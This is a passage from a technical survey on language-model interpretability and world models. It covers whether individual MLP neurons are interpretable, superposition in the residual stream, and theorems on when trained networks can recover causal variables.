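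The arithmetic edits are close to what a causal model requires, since someone sets one variable and the language model computes the right consequence. But the researchers had to supply the roles, and they used short template prompts in which the parts of the problem were already separate words. A story about two blocks on a table may never state the relevant positions, so researchers would have to find out whether the model represents them before trying to edit them.

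## Measurements of single neurons: the dispute over whether networks are already clean

Before sparse autoencoders became the standard tool, researchers examined the neurons of an MLP block one by one to see what each responded to. Neurons are a natural place to start because the choice of axes matters inside an MLP, unlike in the residual stream. Most researchers gave up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In 2026, several groups returned to them and found them much easier to interpret than expected.

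### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2020 essay, *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others also described a car feature in the same network that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored unrelated things together to save room, and called this superposition.

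Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

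Autoencoders seemed to do better, even on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied them to the network's early layers, where researchers had found neurons for many kinds of curve but not all. The autoencoders found some of the missing curve detectors and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with narrower meanings.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether autoencoders really give simpler explanations of what a model does. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for the model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside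 it at its average value and measured m, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

Here "none" means that every unit is fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the whole gap. The researchers also ran the reverse test. They fixed the circuit's units at their averages and left the rest of the model unchanged, which should remove the gap.

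Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output after it had been projected back to the residual stream's width. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders by estimating each neuron's influence more accurately. Their method replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, so a single backward pass yields every neuron's effect on m. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

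They also asked a chat version of the model questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. The later layers had apparently computed the consequence of the change, as a causal model should. On a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

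The researchers partly chose the groups themselves, and rescaling the neurons in one of the six groups, "state", did not change the model's top answer. A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a given task, but the same neurons could also appear in the circuits for many unrelated questions.

### "Already clean"

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote an essay about what each neuron does across all inputs. He describes it as informal and a working hypothesis. He argues that networks rarely combine unrelated things in one neuron, and that he and others misread the famous examples from InceptionV1.

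The Chinese-language news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata reached this view. Researchers used to interpret a neuron by having an algorithm construct the image that activates it most. InceptionV1's training data contains many cats and dogs, so traces of whiskers and fur appeared even in the images for neurons that detect something else. Cammarata made the algorithm follow the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. On this evidence, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, as cars often do. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination of neurons that supposedly represented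 the car.

He accepts that the last layer of the original InceptionV1 is messy, but attributes this to its architecture. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements from later designs, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each.

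高 describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons covered wider ranges of similar shapes, whereas they should have combined unrelated shapes if a shortage of neurons caused superposition. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, features shared dimensions only when they were rarely active, and curves may be too common in photographs for that. Shi and colleagues report that common and important features may instead merge, which resembles what happened to the curve detectors. Merging is also a problem for a causal model, because if no other neuron encodes a curve's angle, the network has no variable that someone could set to rotate the curve.

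For language models, Cammarata counts what he calls neuron poles. Many recent models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the stream x and multiply them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU, and g and u are learned vectors. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is another learned vector. If g·x is far below zero, the gate is closed and a is close to zero. If the gate is open, a has the same sign as u·x, so one neuron can add w in some contexts and −w in others. These two poles may have different meanings.

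In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one thing, though many of these also have minor offshoots on similar themes. About 7% combine two connected jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He attributes the offshoots to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect something close to what it already detects, then something close to that, and so on during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

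Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. People can also find a chain of small steps between almost any two topics once they know both, so observing the steps during training is better evidence than inferring them afterwards. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked. A convincing test would follow a random sample of neurons through training and count how many grow this way.

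Even if all of a neuron's secondary responses are related to its main one, this helps someone who wants to understand the neuron more than someone who wants to set one variable. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to his supporters' hats. Switching it off could change what the model writes about both Trump and the hats.

### How many neurons a token needs

Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them, and an additional shared expert processes every token. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest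 to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would typically lower the probability of the correct token by about 6%. Weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, therefore contribute little to ordinary predictions.

The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used them, and grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and described them in words. Given a description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing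 the neuron.

Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is a fairly easy test, and a description could do well on it even if it left out a rare mode. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Their sparsity result comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have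 no experts.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts don't measure whether each neuron has a single function, so they don't refute Cammarata's main claim. They do make it harder to understand a model by reading its neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, reading the descriptions of those behind a single token of the largest Gemma 3 would take more than three days at one line per second. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they studied one contrast, such as "like" against "likes", and held every other neuron at its average. The larger counts come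 from preserving the whole prediction with the other neurons set to zero.

The reply also revises the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. When its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than first reported.

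Some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. If a router sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will look selective because they receive only similar tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

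The choice of texts may matter as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of a model's internals should predict what the model does in unfamiliar situations. So it proposes tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and invented environments whose random rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Invented environments are especially relevant to world models. A neuron's weak activations may be dispensable on ordinary text, yet carry information that the model needs when familiar patterns no longer apply.

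### What a neuron writes

These descriptions all start from the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron in layer 28 is active in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about John, who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name.

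A neuron always writes along the same vector w, so the researchers could interpret it by finding which words w makes more likely. They used the J-lens, which measures how small changes to the stream at one layer affect the model later on, averaged over many positions in text. This gives one matrix per layer, which maps a vector at that layer to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, caution that some positions contribute very noisy estimates to the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards those estimates.

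With the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the new result concerns a neuron's outputs. The "John" neuron is still a poor variable for a causal model, since suppressing it could affect both the program and the Gospel writer, which share only a name. The neuron is also close to the model's output, where Haim and McNamee found that the stream mostly represents the next token. A clean reading there may show which word comes next but not how the model represents the situation in the text.

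Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had often assumed the opposite, because features can change direction from layer to layer. If this holds, someone editing the model can use the same vector at many layers.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were readable, in that they generally represented concepts related to the fact. However, the model recalled facts along several paths, so an edit to one path may leave the others intact. Elhelo and colleagues' finding that models store some facts separately for different question formats raises the same problem. A model can therefore have readable neurons and still have fractured representations, and an editor may understand every neuron in one path but overlook another path.

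*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to steer models and detect harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons by what activates them and what they write to the residual stream, without training anything. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. In detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The best variable for detecting harm may therefore be a combination of neurons.

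Other work suggests that a single neuron can still hold several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) observed that a neuron with one coherent meaning tends to affect a few words strongly and most words hardly at all, so they rotate a neuron's weights to find directions with this property, which they call vocabulary channels. The method uses only the weights and doesn't require running the model.

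*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most important for one concept also respond to others, but that each concept activates them in a different range, with little overlap. This might allow more precise edits, such as changing a neuron only when its activation is in the range for one concept. But the neuron writes in the same direction at every activation strength, so later layers have to distinguish the concepts by the size of its output or by the context.

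### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

The claim that networks are already clean is compatible with the evidence for superposition in the residual stream, because the claim is about MLP neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that typical transformers have superposition in their residual stream but not in their MLP neurons.

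She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. Finally, when Goodfire researchers used a method called VPD to split a language model's MLPs into components, they found fewer active components than neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need superposition anywhere.

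Simple counting supports her point about the stream. If 90% of the 819,200 neurons in the 50-layer model considered earlier each represented a different feature, they would write more than 700,000 features into 4,096 dimensions, so the features' directions would have to overlap. Clean neurons would therefore make superposition in the stream unavoidable, unless most of them duplicated one another. The largest Gemma 3 needs 286,000 neurons for each token and has a width of 5,376, which is about 53 neurons per dimension.

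InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so Cammarata's new reading of its neurons has little bearing on whether representations in the residual stream are entangled. Nor does it cast doubt on the harmful connection that Turner and colleagues found between the tokens "IN" and "utions", because that connection runs directly from one token to the other through the residual stream and involves no neurons.

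Setting a neuron to a chosen value is easy because its activation is a single number, and the edit adds a known vector to the residual stream. But later neurons read the stream along directions that may overlap with this vector, so a precise edit to a clean neuron can still disturb unrelated features.

On other points the disagreement is real. Linsefors expects MLPs not to compute in superposition, although the theory shows that they could, and experiments on small networks have given mixed results. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* supports her, tracing one network's apparent success to an accidental mixture in its training targets. In *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models*, a small network learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. Some of its neurons used superposition as predicted, but others used a strategy that did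 not need it.

Researchers also disagree about whether autoencoders discover features or create them. According to 高, Cammarata found that autoencoder features in InceptionV1 responded to a range of inputs several times broader than that of the original neurons. Gorton had earlier found that autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons in the same network into narrower parts. Both findings could be right if the result varies between layers or autoencoders, but then neither supports a general rule about which units to use.

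inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly. The study would be most informative if the raters also judged random combinations of neurons, without knowing which items were combinations and which were single neurons. If they found one main job in most of the combinations too, the estimate would reflect how readily people see connections rather than how the model divides work among its neurons.

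## Theory: why good prediction does not fix the causal variables

Even if every feature in a language model had its own neuron and its own perpendicular direction, the features might not be the variables that a causal model needs. They could be mixtures of those variables, such as the sum and difference of two blocks' positions. Whether a network can avoid such mixing depends less on its width or depth than on which variables can be identified from the training data.

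### The argument from entanglement

The case against building causal models on a predictor's representations draws mainly on ideas from Schölkopf and colleagues. In full, it runs as follows:

1. A causal model needs variables that someone can set one at a time, while the mechanisms behind the other variables stay the same.
2. Raw data, such as pixels and text, do not come divided into these variables.
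3. Training for prediction rewards a network for capturing the statistics of the data, whatever variables lie behind them, so its representations will generally mix the variables.
4. Changing one part of a mixed representation changes several variables at once.
5. It is therefore hard, perhaps impossible, to build a causal world model on the representations of a network trained only to predict.

Schölkopf and colleagues describe images and other measurements as "entangled views" of an unknown causal system. When a finger moves and makes a cube fall, only two positions change, but many pixels do. They also observe that deep learning captures statistical properties without regard to causal ones, but they present this as a research problem and suggest ways to solve it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* makes a stronger claim, that nobody can edit one mechanism in a trained network while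 holding the others fixed, because learned variables have no causal meaning. The paper proposes a mathematical framework for models that would allow such edits, but has no experiments.

It is hard to dispute that causal models need variables that can be set separately, or that text does not come divided into such variables. The variables need not be statistically independent, however. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that forks and knives tend to appear together, but a useful representation would still treat them as separate objects. The claims about how prediction affects the variables, and how mixing them affects an edit, need closer examination.

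### A tap and its flow

Suppose z1 is the number of turns by which someone has opened a tap, and z2 is the flow in litres per minute:

z2 = 2·z1 + noise

A network can store two causal variables, z1 and z2, as their sum and difference, r1 = z1 + z2 and r2 = z1 − z2. This loses no information, because z1 = (r1 + r2)/2 and z2 = (r1 − r2)/2, and a later layer can compute both with one matrix. Any prediction possible from z1 and z2 is therefore also possible from r1 and r2.

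Now suppose the tap is open by one turn, the pressure is normal, and someone wants to know what another turn would do.

| | z1 | z2 | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Raise r1 by 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Open the tap one more turn | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Raising r1 by 2 raises z1 and z2 by one each. The resulting state is possible, but only if the pressure dropped as the tap opened. Someone who relied on this edit would conclude that a turn of the tap adds one litre per minute, when it adds two. The correct edit adds 3 to r1 and subtracts 1 from r2.

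To find this edit, one has to know both the mixing formula and the mechanism that links the tap to the flow. Storing z1 and z2 separately would remove the need for the formula but not for the mechanism, since changing z1 alone would leave the flow at 2. Mixing therefore misleads an editor who doesn't know the formula, and someone who does know it can repair the edit completely. The obstacle is unknown mixing, not mixing itself. It is also mainly an obstacle for the editor, because the network's later layers may have learned to unmix r1 and r2 during training. (If superposition packs more variables than there are dimensions, even the exact formula may not recover all of them.)

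The direction of causation is a separate problem. If z1 and the noise are both Gaussian with a variance of 1, the records fit another model equally well:

z1 = 0.4·z2 + noise

In this model, the noise has a variance of 0.2, and pumping extra water through the pipe would open the tap. Schölkopf and colleagues note that when noise is simply added to a mechanism, the cause can usually be identified from the data, but not when the mechanism is linear and the variables are Gaussian. In that case, even perfect unmixing would not help identify which variable is the cause.

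### Why observations leave the mixing open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that without further assumptions, the mixing formula cannot be discovered from observations alone, however many there are. They showed that for two or more independent factors z that generate data x, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor.

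The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by its rank, meaning the share of cases with a lower value. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian variable.
3. Rotate the result. Independent standard Gaussian variables form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.
4. Undo the two conversions.

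Images might vary in brightness and in an object's position, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. An image with brightness 0.5 and position 0.84 becomes (0, 1) on the Gaussian scale. A 45° rotation turns this into (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). If the object then moves to position 0.5 and the brightness stays the same, both new coordinates change, to (0.5, 0.5).

The same images could have been generated from brightness and position or from the two new coordinates. A representation that separates one pair must mix the other, and the images cannot show which pair generated them. More images would not help, because both pairs produce exactly the same distribution of images.

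The theorem covers arbitrary data. A follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points out that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting weights and training settings affected the results more than the method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that models with better-separated factors needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. The models were small image autoencoders, so these results are only weak evidence about language models.

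The theorem supports a weaker claim than the one in the third step of the argument from entanglement. It shows that a network can fit the data perfectly and still mix the factors, but not that training generally leads to mixing.

### What can settle the mixing

Some kinds of extra information can determine the variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists proofs that use changes over time, augmented copies of the data, sparse mechanisms, interventions or labels.

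Interventions are the most direct way to identify the causal variables. If a pump holds the flow at a fixed value while people go on turning the tap, only z1 varies, so the points (r1, r2) lie on a line in the direction (1, 1). If someone instead clamps the tap and lets the pressure vary, the points lie on a line in the direction (1, −1). These two lines are the axes of z1 and z2. Interventions also reveal the direction of causation, because moving the tap changes the flow but changing the flow with a pump doesn't move the tap. *Do-JEPA* (2026) summarises the theoretical work as showing that interventions can make hidden causal variables identifiable where observations do not.

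Data from several environments can also help, even if nobody intervened on purpose. Suppose people in a second house vary their tap positions more, so that the variance of z1 is 4 instead of 1. A regression of flow on tap position has a slope of 2 in both houses, but the reverse regression has a slope of 0.40 in the first house and 0.47 in the second. If the mechanism is the same in both houses, the flow must depend on the tap.

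Sparsity works in a similar way. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. A drop in pressure alters z2 but not z1, while it alters both r1 and r2. A learner that prefers descriptions in which few things change at a time would therefore prefer z1 and z2. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the variables a learner can separate depend on the interventions or changes it observes.

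Knowing the order of events helps to identify causal relationships because causes come before their effects. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) examines transformers that predict the next values of several measured quantities from their past values. Under its assumptions, tracing which past values a prediction relies on helps to recover the causal graph. But this setting starts with the right variables, whereas a language model processing a story about a tap receives tokens rather than measurements of the tap.

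Text contains some of this information. It comes from many authors, places and periods, which might act as different environments, and it includes reports of experiments. But it rarely marks which variables changed and which stayed the same. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, training on a large dataset improves generalisation to new conditions only if the data are varied enough to contain information about those conditions. Nobody has shown that ordinary text meets the conditions of the identifiability theorems.

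### How much has to be recovered

Not every use of a world model requires the exact variables. Kori and Russo argue that exact recovery is rarely the right aim. Two models may store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots, for example, and still make identical predictions and decisions. One should ask which differences are harmless for a given purpose, and recover only as much as that purpose needs. Applied to four common uses, their conditions come to roughly this:

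| Use | What the model must get right | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next observation | All relevant information about the state | Any invertible recoding, if the decoder matches it |
| Choose among familiar actions | How each action changes the state, and how good the outcome is | The same, if states, actions and goals all follow the recoding |
| Set one named variable | The axis or group of coordinates that belongs to it | Order, units and zero point |
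| Predict the effect of a new intervention | The variables and the direction of causation | Names and units |

A planner that works with r1 and r2 can therefore choose well among familiar actions. If it has learned that each turn of the tap adds 3 to r1 and subtracts 1 from r2, it does not need to find z1. It has trouble only when it must predict the effect of an intervention it has never observed, such as attaching a pump.

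According to Kori and Russo, observations can usually determine which variables in the causal graph are directly linked and where two unlinked causes share an effect. With only two variables, "the tap drives the flow" and "the flow drives the tap" both have a direct link and no shared effect. A method that recovers only this much of the graph can still give the wrong answer about the pump.

### When LeJEPA recovers the state

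Some of the strongest recent theorems concern models that predict representations instead of words or pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of related observations, such as nearby frames of a video. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and training makes the two vectors similar. The encoder could achieve this trivially by giving every observation the same vector, so LeJEPA, a version by Balestriero and LeCun, also requires the vectors to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

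Klindt and colleagues studied when this recovers the true state. In their model world, the state z consists of independent Gaussian variables and changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the state persists. The encoder sees only a scrambled view of z, which may be highly nonlinear. If h(z) is the vector it produces when the true state is z, training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². The researchers proved that the best possible encoder always has the form h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

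The proof works because transforming a variable nonlinearly makes it less predictable. Any coordinate of h(z) is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree d has correlation ρ^d between views. At ρ = 0.9, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear part makes the paired vectors less alike. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. With other distributions, the most predictable version of a variable is one that has been nonlinearly stretched or squeezed.

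They call this learning the world model, but a rotation can still mix the variables. With two independent variables, a 45° rotation gives (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2, which is the mixing from the tap example at a different scale. The theorem rules out nonlinear mixing but not linear mixing. Recovering the variables up to a rotation is enough for many plans. Klindt and colleagues proved that if rotation does not affect the cost, as with the distance to a goal, a planner gets the same actions and cost in the learned coordinates as in the true ones. A cost that depends only on the tap does not meet this condition.

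Training data made a large difference in their test on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training pairs came from random Gaussian poses, the true joint angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variance in the learned representation. When the pairs came from recordings of an arm pursuing goals, the angles never explained more than 50%. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, recovering about 80% of the variance in each angle at the best setting, so the representation contained much of the information in a distorted form. Plans made in this representation also took longer paths.

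An arm that pursues goals spends most of its time in a small part of its range. Its joints move at different rates, and their angles wrap round at their limits. The recordings therefore violate several of the theorem's assumptions at once, and the test cannot show which violation matters most. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through more random exploration.

### When actions reveal the causes

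LeJEPA's theorem covers the state but not the effects of actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend it to a world that follows

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·a(t) + noise

where a(t) is the action. They prove that training can recover both matrices, again up to a rotation, under two main conditions. Every direction of the true state must be more predictable than any nonlinear distortion, and the actions must vary even when the state is the same.

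To see why the actions must vary, suppose a room is z degrees above its target temperature, and at the next reading it is 0.9z + a degrees above, where a is the effect of an operator's cooling. The operator always cools in proportion to the excess, with a = −0.4z, so the records show z halving each time. A model in which the next value is 0.5z and cooling has no effect fits these records equally well. When the room is ten degrees too warm, both models correctly predict that it will be five degrees too warm after the usual cooling. If the operator leaves the cooling off, the true model predicts nine degrees and the other still predicts five.

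A little random variation in the actions makes their effects identifiable in principle, but a predictor with a small error on the usual actions can still have a large error on others. Let σ² be the variance of the actions given the state. Zhang and colleagues show that a predictor with an excess error of δ on the operator's usual actions can have an error of δ/σ² on a wider range of actions with variance 1. At σ = 0.1, that is a hundredfold increase. Not every predictor will have an error this large, but in their experiments, models trained on a narrow range of actions predicted well on those actions and badly on others.

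Hidden causes create a similar gap, as with the robot that learned from an operator who pushed the red block only when it was not stuck. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) shows that predicting the records accurately cannot close this gap by itself. The gap would remain even if the model stored every observed variable separately.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, give conditions under which actions make each learned coordinate depend on exactly one causal variable. The order of the coordinates and their scales, which may be nonlinear, remain undetermined. In their model, each variable depends on the previous state, the action and its own independent noise, and the observation contains the full state. With d variables, the result requires at least 2d + 1 actions that change the mechanisms in sufficiently different ways, so ten variables need 21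 actions. The proof uses two quantities per variable to describe how an action changes that variable's distribution, and telling these 2d quantities apart takes 2d comparisons with a baseline action.

If the actions do not vary the mechanisms enough, different mixtures may fit the data equally well. The theorem also assumes that variables affect one another only across time steps, so it would not cover a tap that changes the flow within a single step. Still, it shows that a network trained to predict can recover separate causal variables when its data contain the right interventions. Whether prediction mixes the variables therefore depends on what the network predicts and from what data.

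### What is known about next-token prediction

These theorems do not apply directly to language models, because language models predict tokens, usually from text that somebody else wrote. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves several results about next-token prediction. One confirms the earlier point that the final matrix can absorb any invertible linear mixing of the residual stream, so the next-token loss can be the same whether the model represents z1 and z2 or r1 and r2.

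Hong also shows that a perfect next-token predictor's final vector must distinguish two histories if they lead to different probabilities for the next token. The vector need not encode any other difference, so it can be an incomplete representation of the world at that point. Suppose a story hides a ball in a box or a basket, and the next word is "Then" in either case. The vector that predicts "Then" need not record where the ball is. A transformer can still look back at the earlier sentence when the location matters, and training on later tokens rewards it for doing so.

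A perfect predictor can also be an unreliable simulator. Hong describes a model whose vector has one part that determines the next token and another that the final matrix ignores. The ignored part drifts at random without affecting the next-token loss. If the model runs forward on its own vectors without producing tokens, as some recent reasoning systems do, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so eight steps give eight times the one-step error.

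Predicting vectors instead of tokens does not automatically help. An encoder that always outputs the same vector makes the next vector perfectly predictable, but its output carries no information. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) identifies a case where predicting the next vector is enough. In a linear world with Gaussian noise and a fully visible state, the best one-step predictor is already an estimate of how the world works. If the observation leaves out part of the state, no predictor can recover that part from a single frame. For example, a photograph of a ball in flight shows its position but not its speed.

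*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) examines whether any test of limited size could tell a model's continuations from those in its training text. Two models could pass every such test and still encode the world differently. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tries to divide a model's output according to hidden strategies. It notes that the classical conditions for identifiability generally fail when the starting point is a flexible pretrained model, so researchers have to choose a useful division from many that produce the same text. None of these results shows that next-token training recovers causal variables or that it must fail to.

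### Agents that must have a causal model

Other theorems start from what an agent can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions.

In the earlier rain example, it rains and the street is wet on 30% of days. Suppose an agent bets on whether the street is wet. It cannot look outside, but it knows of any change to the usual conditions. On an ordinary day it should bet on dry. If an official orders everyone to open an umbrella, it should still bet on dry, and it will win 70% of the time. An agent that believes umbrellas cause rain will switch to wet and win only 30% of the time. The bet after the order therefore shows whether the agent believes that rain causes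 umbrellas or that umbrellas cause rain.

An observer can also recover probabilities by combining interventions. Suppose someone makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The street is then wet with probability q + 0.3(1 − q). This passes one half at q = 2/7, where a good agent switches its bet to wet. An observer who sees the switch can solve for 0.3, the probability that the street is wet when the weather is left alone. The proof extends this procedure to all the variables that influence the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are optimal, the reconstruction is exact for almost all environments. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall.

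The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every local intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and every random mixture of such interventions. The observer must know the agent's goal. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its success, which holds for bets and predictions but not for a robot that moves blocks. Kori and Russo cite later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to cases where the decision does affect them.

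*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals over several steps. In this case, the observer recovers a model of which states follow which actions. Kori and Russo point out that much of this literature treats a world model mainly as this kind of transition model, which specifies less than a causal graph over separate variables.

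These theorems contradict the strong form of the argument from entanglement, which is that a causal model cannot be built on mixed representations. They do not show how the agent encodes its model, because the reconstruction uses only the agent's decisions. An agent that stores z1 and z2 can make the same decision in every situation as one that stores r1 and r2, and the observer will then reconstruct the same causal model from both. For the same reason, the theorems do not help anyone find a variable inside the network and change it.

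The theorems about capable agents also don't show that any particular kind of training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can adapt to these changes only if its training data determine the relevant causal relations. If the records fit "rain causes umbrellas" and "umbrellas cause rain" equally well, no learner can be sure of betting correctly after the official's order. The theorems are therefore compatible with the impossibility results.

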